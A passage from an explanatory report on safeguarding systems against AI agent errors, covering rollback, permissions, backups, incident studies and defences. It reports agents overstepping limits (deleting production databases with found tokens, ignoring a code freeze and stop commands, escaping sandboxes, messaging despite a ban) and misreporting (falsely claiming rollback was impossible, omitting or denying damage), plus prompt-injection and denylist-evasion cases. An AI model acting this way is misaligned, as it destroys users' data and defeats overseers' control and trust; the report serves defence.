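If the owner has since set the price to €34.90, the command changes nothing. Waghmare and Sufi ran this type of command twice on a small database, and it preserved the later value both times. Their files and databases were artificial, and they didn't test edits made during a rollback. But the shop faces the same problem whenever people edit the data after the agent.

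Once customers have acted on a price, the shop needs compensating actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), current research on agents adapts the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action that offsets it. If a step fails, a program performs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. An order might reserve a kettle, charge the customer's card and send a confirmation. If the kettle turns out to be broken, the program sends an apology, refunds the card and releases the reservation.

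Compensation usually doesn't undo every effect of a change. If a customer paid €99.60 for a €24.90 kettle, the shop can refund €74.70, but the customer has still gone without the money for a while and may shop elsewhere next time.

Delayed deletion makes one of the most harmful actions reversible. Instead of deleting a product, the agent marks it as deleted, and a separate program removes it after, say, 30 days. The delay has to be longer than it takes someone to notice the mistake. ClickHouse, a database system, keeps a dropped table for eight minutes by default, which is long enough for an engineer who notices immediately but too short for a shop whose staff arrive six hours later.

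None of these methods can undo the disclosure if an agent e-mails a customer list to the wrong address. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a program can always remove something from an agent's context but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep information between sessions, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and methods for reversing outside effects such as payments in even fewer.

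### Undoing whatever makes things worse

An agent that repairs a cloud service often can't tell in advance whether a repair will work. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, let the agent try, measure the result and undo anything that makes the system worse. They calculate the severity of a fault as:

`severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service promises + w3 × unhealthy machines`

The weights *w1*, *w2* and *w3* are positive numbers. STRATUS records the system's state, and the agent then runs up to 20 commands. If severity is then higher than before, or the system has crashed, a program reverses the commands from the most recent to the earliest. Otherwise, the changes stay.

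In one of the paper's examples, severity starts at 12, rises to 18 while machines are out of service during a repair, and ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. A faulty repair that raises severity from 15 to 30 triggers the undo, which brings it back to 15. STRATUS refuses commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

STRATUS decides whether a repair has succeeded by checking that the original alert has cleared, that users' requests succeed and that the system's components are healthy. Chen and colleagues use all three checks because each covers only part of the system's health.

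STRATUS fixed nine of 13 simulated faults when it could undo its changes and retry. When it could retry but not undo, it fixed only three, because each failed attempt left the system in a worse state for the next. With a single attempt it fixed two. In another set of 18 faults it fixed nine, but in eight problems it exploited the fact that restarting a component removed the simulated fault, which often wouldn't work on a real system.

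The models dated from 2024, so the success rates are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The benefit of undoing failed attempts should carry over better because it doesn't depend on the model, though the test covered only 13 faults. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of reliability research, notes that the evidence for checking agents' actions and rolling them back still comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

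STRATUS's guarantee also has gaps. Other agents never see a state worse than the first one, but customers use the system during a repair and experience a severity of 30 if it gets that high. The guarantee assumes that only one agent writes at a time and that every undo succeeds fully. It also depends on the severity score, which would miss a kettle mispriced at €2.49 because the price triggers no alert and breaks no machine. STRATUS would therefore keep the price.

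### Permissions, denylists and backups on real databases

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, compared several protections against the same mistakes. They registered their hypotheses before running the experiments and disclose that they develop a database tool.

In the first half of the study, a script rather than an AI model made 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or updating every row, on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. It then tried to recover the data with each system's own tools. The script repeated the mistakes with reduced permissions, which let an account change rows but not drop or restructure tables, and again with a denylist, a filter that blocks commands containing dangerous patterns.

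The table counts a mistake once for each system where it permanently destroyed protected rows when nothing stopped it. It leaves out SQLite, which has no user accounts, and shows results for the stronger of two denylists.

| Mistake | Cases | Stopped by reduced permissions | Stopped by the denylist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a table or database | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 |
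| Updating many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Dropping a table with an administrator's password | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cleaning up live data instead of test data | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Commands written to evade the denylist | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropping a table inside a transaction | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Parts of this comparison follow from the design. Reduced permissions stop every change to a table's structure because Kaya and colleagues defined them that way. The denylist stops every mass update, but the same people wrote both the denylist and the mistakes in the same week. The more informative result is that neither protection stopped a clean-up of the wrong data, because it used ordinary commands that the account was allowed to run.

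Rolling back a transaction restores a dropped table on PostgreSQL and SQLite. MySQL and MariaDB make the drop permanent immediately, so a merge that relies on a transaction can undo price changes there but can't restore a dropped table.

Backups did best. Without one, 15 to 18 of the mistakes caused permanent loss on each system, but none did with the minimum backup that each vendor's documentation describes. Conditions were ideal, though, because the researchers made each backup just before the mistake, with no correct work in between. On MySQL and MariaDB, the restored system kept an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created, because the backup covered only the application's data.

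### How much the agents destroyed

In the second half of the study, six small models that anyone can download worked on tasks such as freeing disk space or tidying up test data, each with hidden hazards. They used nine data systems in 9,468 trials, without backups or a denylist. The table gives the share of trials with permanent loss for the four main models. Each system and setting had 432 trials, except ClickHouse with default settings, which had 431. The last two columns leave out trials that destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table.

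| System | Any loss, default settings | Any loss, reduced permissions | Original rows lost, default settings | Original rows lost, reduced permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
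| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | Not applicable | 6.0% | Not applicable |

Agents destroyed protected rows in 14.4% of Cassandra trials with default settings, but the researchers could restore every loss because Cassandra automatically saves a copy of a table before anyone empties or drops it. The agents were no more careful with Cassandra than with the other databases. The researchers added the recovery test after seeing the first results and ran it seconds after each mistake. Recovery on ClickHouse would have been worse if they had waited past its eight-minute limit.

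Reduced permissions prevented nearly all loss of original rows on Valkey and Kafka, where they block the commands that had caused it. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse they made almost no difference, because an agent that can't empty a table can still delete its rows. After agents were blocked from emptying or dropping a table in the disk-space task, they deleted rows from it in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. The price agent's account should therefore be allowed to update only the price column and to delete nothing.

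In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss under default settings, the agent destroyed only the backup. In most of these, its instructions were to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the backup wasn't on it. The shop needs to keep its backups where the agent's account can't reach them. At PocketOS, a coding agent deleted a production database together with the backups on the same storage volume.

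The table isn't a ranking of databases. On Valkey, 23 of the 57 losses came from commands meant for test data, which emptied the live data only because the researchers had put it in the database that every connection opens by default. MySQL normally keeps a log that can help rebuild lost data, but the researchers cleared that log before each trial. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database, with permanent loss under default settings ranging from 3.0% to 16.8% between models. Each system had only about a dozen distinct tasks, so the 432 trials are far from independent, and the effect of reduced permissions is statistically clear only for Valkey and Kafka. The study didn't test the most capable models.

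Of the 739 trials in which the four main models did damage, at least 149 (20%) ended without a usable account of the damage. In 123 of these the agent wrote no report at all, almost always because it had reached its limit of 15 turns. In the other 26, the report left out the change or denied it. Kaya and colleagues didn't reread the reports that had passed their automatic check, so the true figure may be higher. They advise operators to compare the data before and after a run instead of relying on the agent to say what needs restoring.

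## Which agent failures these checks can stop

Kaya and colleagues tested small models on invented data. Agents have also deleted real databases and real e-mail, and people have published enough about those accidents to test the argument for relying on cheap checks. It has five premises:

1. Serious harm appears as an unusually large change in something the operator measures.
2. Every write passes through the check.
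3. The check acts before the harm is permanent.
4. The agent can't alter the check or its baseline.
5. The checks don't all fail together.

If the first four hold, one check with a sensible threshold stops the harm. The fifth is needed because the others will sometimes fail, and the operator then needs a second check that still works.

### Four accidents

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database while the founder of the company SaaStr was using it to build an application. The founder had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) trace the accident to a database shared between development and the live site. The agent then told the founder that a rollback was impossible, but Kaya and colleagues recount that Replit's own rollback restored the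 data.

The DataTalks.Club accident began with a missing file. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) describes moving a website to Amazon's cloud in February 2026 with Claude Code and Terraform, a program that builds cloud infrastructure and records what it has built in a "state file". The same setup managed the DataTalks.Club course platform. Claude had advised keeping the two projects separate, but combining them saved $5 to $10 a month.

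The state file was on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform found no record of any infrastructure and began building duplicates. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old files across. Claude replaced the current state file with the old one and ran `terraform destroy`, which removed the real course platform, including its database and all automatic snapshots. The database held two and a half years of students' work. Amazon support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

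PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch while working in a test environment. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. One request, which took nine seconds, deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume. Aquino (2026) adds in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in the test and production environments.

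PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. Railway recovered the rest of the data by 27 April, according to a message from Crane in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

The fourth accident happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. In February 2026 she asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest e-mails to archive or delete, and to take no action until told. According to her explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent's software had to compress the conversation and lost the instruction. The agent then ran commands to move old messages to the trash in bulk. Yue told it to stop three times in three minutes, without effect. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she stopped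 it by killing the processes on her computer, after it had removed hundreds of messages. According to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, users have 30 days to recover messages from Gmail's trash, but the published accounts don't say whether Yue recovered hers.

None of these accounts describes a trial of the checks, so the following table is an inference from the events.

| Accident | Check that would probably have fired | Point on the agent's route where it could have stood |
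|---|---|---|
| Replit | Batch limit on deleted rows, or a floor on the number of live rows | The live database, since the agent had production credentials |
| DataTalks.Club | Batch limit on destroyed resources | Terraform, which can list what it will destroy before it acts |
| PocketOS | Rule against deleting storage that a live service is using | Railway's interface for programs, which PocketOS didn't control |
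| Yue's e-mail | Batch limit on messages moved to the trash | The program that passed the agent's commands to Gmail |

At DataTalks.Club, a limit on new resources would have fired even earlier, when Terraform started building the duplicates. In all four cases a person was working with the agent, so these weren't strictly unattended pipelines. But having someone there didn't prevent the damage, and a pipeline that runs at night has nobody there to step in.

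### Rebuilding 96 incidents

Four famous accidents may not be typical. Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents reported from January 2025 to October 2026. They kept 199 in which an action the agent chose caused the harm or, in a demonstration or test, achieved the attacker's aim. Two AI models labelled the root causes and a third settled disagreements. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 30 incidents and agreed with the labels in all of them.

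| Root cause | What the agent did | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | Obeyed text in a web page, e-mail or other content | 82 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact action without the limit or confirmation that a person would need | 27 |
| Goal overreach | Went beyond its task, for example by escaping a sandbox | 27 |
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 |
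| Untrusted component | Used a malicious or altered tool | 21 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user | 8 |
| Fabrication | Stated false facts that somebody relied on | 6 |
| Failure escalation | Made an error worse while recovering from it | 2 |
| Manipulation | Gave in to persuasion in a conversation | 1 |

Most of the incidents at the top of the table are researchers' demonstrations of attacks. Only 72 of the 199 incidents caused real-world harm, and 62 of those had no attacker. The most common causes among the 72 were a wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21).

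Wang and colleagues then tested whether the reported causes were the real ones. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to rebuild an incident offline in two versions that differ only in the reported cause. In the Replit replication, the user asks the agent to fix a search function. If the agent runs the project's tests to check its work, the tests recreate a table in the live database, which wipes 1,206 records. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the data for harm, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own report.

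The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran each version at least three times with each of five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs when the cause blamed for the incident was present, and in at most 1% when it was absent. This is good evidence that the blamed causes matter, but the rates don't estimate how often agents fail at work, because every replication recreates a situation in which an agent has already failed.

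The study reports that 89% of the replications reproduced the harm, but in the main runs, 51 of the 108 replications produced no harm with any of the five models. The 89% includes 39 of these that reproduced it only later, with weaker models or after changes to the replication. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could be tested on 63 replications and caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same replications. Another AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the original replications, and the two versions agreed on whether the harm recurred for only six of the incidents.

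Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. This may be the most useful result for an operator, since changing the agent's surroundings should therefore help more than switching between models of similar ability.

### What incident catalogues leave out

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of agent incidents and weaknesses, including 92 failures without an adversary. The sources for 390 of the records don't mention whether a safeguard worked, so it is hard to tell how often a limit or an approval step prevented harm. Successful safeguards also seldom make the news, so if a batch limit stops 999 mass deletions and misses one, a catalogue will probably contain only the one it missed.

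The registry's harm rates can make approval look more effective than the evidence supports. Among generative AI systems that took the action themselves, 54% of the records on fully autonomous agents involve real harm, compared with 8% of those on agents that need approval. But 23 of the 25 records on approval-gated agents are weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated, which rarely hurt anyone. The other two involve real harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that their data can't be used to measure how well any safeguard works, and they disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

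The registry also provides a check on the figure of 62 in 72 (86%). In the same group of records, 34 of the 81 with real harm (42%) had no adversary. The inclusion rules probably explain part of the gap, since Wang and colleagues put attack campaigns in a separate group and leave out agents with malicious owners. Accidents without an attacker are clearly common, but their share of all harm is uncertain.

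Individual entries can also be wrong or out of date. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss" but omits the recovery. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes Yue's agent as attempting to delete her e-mails, but other accounts agree that it deleted hundreds.

According to one headline, an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television series, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Wang and colleagues found two such contradictions among their 253 records and corrected another 76. A limit on deletions would stop a person as well as an agent, so the distinction doesn't matter for that check.

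### Serious harm without a large change

The first premise fits data loss, the most common real-world harm in Wang and colleagues' collection (32 of 72 incidents), but whether a check stops the loss depends on what the program counts. At PocketOS the agent deleted one volume, so a limit of ten deletions per run would have allowed it. A limit on deleted rows, or a rule that every live service must keep its storage, would have stopped it.

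In one incident in the collection, an agent that managed a cryptocurrency wallet confused two units and sent a stranger tokens worth about $441,000. A limit on the number of payments would allow a single transfer like this, but a limit on their value would stop it.

Choosing a better measure doesn't help if the harm leaves the data unchanged. Leaks are the main example, accounting for ten of the 72 incidents. In a replication of a case in which an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health portals, the five models used a browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs. They could do this without changing any of the portal's data.

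Change limits also do little to catch wrong names, addresses and account numbers, because these have no meaningful size. If an agent pays account 7418 instead of 7481, the difference of 63 means nothing. Counting messages doesn't reveal a wrong recipient either. In another replication, GPT-5.6-luna sent mail in all 30 repeated runs through a malicious mail server that added a hidden recipient to each message, but the number of messages was normal.

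| Harm that a change limit misses | Reason | What may stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | Copying leaves the original unchanged | Limits on what the agent may read and where it may send data |
| One wrong recipient | The number of messages is normal | List of permitted recipients, checked against what the server sent |
| Small but wrong value | The change is within the limit | Comparison with a second source |
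| Action by another route | The write never reaches the check | Removing the other route, or moving the check to the live system |

Adding other simple rules to change limits helps, but it doesn't close all of these gaps. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) wrote rules in ordinary code for permission, scope, payments, data recipients and numbers of actions, and applied them to agents' records from three benchmarks. The rules detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. Detection rose to 79.8% when the software recorded approvals and other relevant facts as structured data instead of leaving them in conversation, which still left about one in five of the runs with violations undetected.

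### The agent's other routes

Railway already had the protections that PocketOS needed. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the accident, Abdelwahab describes a staging feature that shows customers a diff before their changes take effect. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website also had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent sent its request directly to Railway's API, where neither protection applied.

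Railway's staff knew about this gap. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the website. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the same window now applied to deletions by programs.

An operator can reasonably object that nobody can list every route. PocketOS, for example, didn't know its token could delete volumes. Railway says it offered narrower tokens, but admits that its process for creating tokens steered people towards broad ones. Agents do use access they come across. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, two small models used a planted administrator's password in 24 of the 104 trials in which they saw it.

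The best place for a check is a point that every change must pass through. A rule in the database or at the hosting provider applies to a website, a script and an agent with a borrowed token. Where that's impossible, the operator has to keep other credentials out of the agent's reach. The shop could run its price agent on a machine whose only password is for an account that can only propose prices.

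### Nine seconds and 48 hours

No person could have stopped the PocketOS deletion once the agent had sent the request. Crane learned of it when customers began texting him. A post-commit assertion would also have detected the loss only after the deletion.

A delay before permanent deletion makes that late detection useful. If a deletion can be undone for 48 hours, an hourly assertion can run 48 times before the data is permanently lost. The data can then be restored, but customers may be affected before that happens. On the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. The data was only recovered later, so Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails.

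A live system that customers need every hour requires a check before the write, with delayed deletion and assertions as a second line of defence. A check beforehand may be the only one that helps against a cryptocurrency transfer or a leak.

A stop command also has to work without the agent's cooperation. Yue sent hers as messages in the conversation, and the agent ignored them. If the mail program had refused further deletions after the first 20, the deletions would have stopped whether or not the agent read her messages.

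### Rules and baselines that the agent can change

Yue's rule existed only in the agent's working memory, and the software deleted it while making room. The code freeze at Replit was also just an instruction. Neither was a check in this report's sense, because no program enforced it.

Wang and colleagues showed how weak such a rule can be when they replicated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Some agents in the replication lacked a key they needed for their task, and a configuration file mentioned a shared message board. The prompt prohibited messaging other agents, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted on the board.

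At DataTalks.Club, the agent replaced the baseline. Terraform reads the state file to decide what to destroy, and after Claude swapped that file, the list of resources to destroy included the real course platform. A check that took its baseline from the same file would have accepted the platform as part of the job. Checking each resource's creation date with Amazon would have shown that most on the list were far older than that evening's duplicates.

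Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage and switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's settings. Grigorev points out that anyone can still turn this off from the command line. If the agent has the same permissions as its owner, the protection adds a step but doesn't prevent the deletion. Grigorev also no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, which is a stronger safeguard.

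An agent can disable a safeguard without meaning to, as the swapped state file shows. Deliberate attacks by agents on their own safeguards may be rare, and none occurred in these four accidents. Agents have also sometimes weakened their own monitoring, so the records that a check uses need the same protection as the check.

### Backups that disappear with the data

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club each lost their database and its backups in a single operation. The owners had thought the backups were a separate protection.

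Suppose a limit, a gate and an assertion each miss 10% of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, one harmful change in 1,000 gets past all three. If an administrator's password also lets the agent bypass all three in 2% of cases, about 21 in 1,000 get past. Improving any single check would make almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the password.

Kaya and colleagues observe that at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS the data survived in a layer that the agent couldn't reach. That supports having several layers, but Grigorev and Crane were lucky that their providers kept copies neither owner had arranged for. Grigorev didn't know that Amazon still had a snapshot, and 30 hours after the deletion Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

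Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it to test that the backup works. The shop could do the same and compare the number of products in the copy with the live total.

### Confirmation, text matching and warnings

Other defences may stop some of the harms that change limits miss. Wang and colleagues tested several, taken from the incident reports and the vendors' own fixes. For some defences, they also built a harder variant in which the same harmful action took a different form. The table shows the total results across the five models.

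| Defence | Harmful runs | Harmful runs in the harder variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Permitted lists, blocked lists, narrow credentials and caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The two columns cover different sets of replications, so the increases are only approximate. The individual cases still fit the pattern, including two in which the check matched the form of an action instead of its effect. One check scanned outgoing messages for account balances but missed them when a request asked for the balances as an attached file. The other blocked certain addresses on a website, but GPT-5.6-luna fetched the same data from an unlisted address in all three runs.

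Exact checks can work much better if they check the right thing. Agents often load tools that other people publish, and a publisher can change a tool after a user has approved it. In one replication, approving tools by name allowed harm in 15 of 16 runs. When the program instead compared a fingerprint of the tool's full description before each use, no harm occurred in 16 runs. Both checks are equally simple, and neither requires interpreting what the tool does.

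Confirmation worked perfectly because the simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for. Real users approve almost everything. Even so, the result suggests that it is worth comparing each action with the task, and the shop's gate already does part of this by refusing anything that isn't a price. Such strict checks may reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation and 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence, although the other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without any defence.

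In the replications where each model had failed most often, harm occurred in 85% to 98% of runs. Restating the rule in the user's message reduced this to 67% to 80%. A warning after each tool's output that named both the danger and its consequence (for example, that the tests would drop the production database) cut harm to one run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the others. A neutral note of the same length made little difference.

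The researchers could write these notes because they already knew where the trap was. An operator usually doesn't, but a dry run or a state diff can supply some of the same information. If a command exceeds a limit, the program can reject it and return a message that the command would have deleted 1,206 live records. The agent may then find a better plan instead of retrying the same one.

Asking the agent to identify the danger itself is less promising. In 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent never named the hazard before acting, although in 64 of them it had read output that revealed it. A reviewer reading the agent's stated reason would therefore have had no warning. Warning the agent isn't always enough either. When Wang and colleagues replayed the decisive step of 208 harmful runs, the model kept choosing the harmful action in 42 of them even when shown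 a warning, and only a check that blocks the write can stop those.
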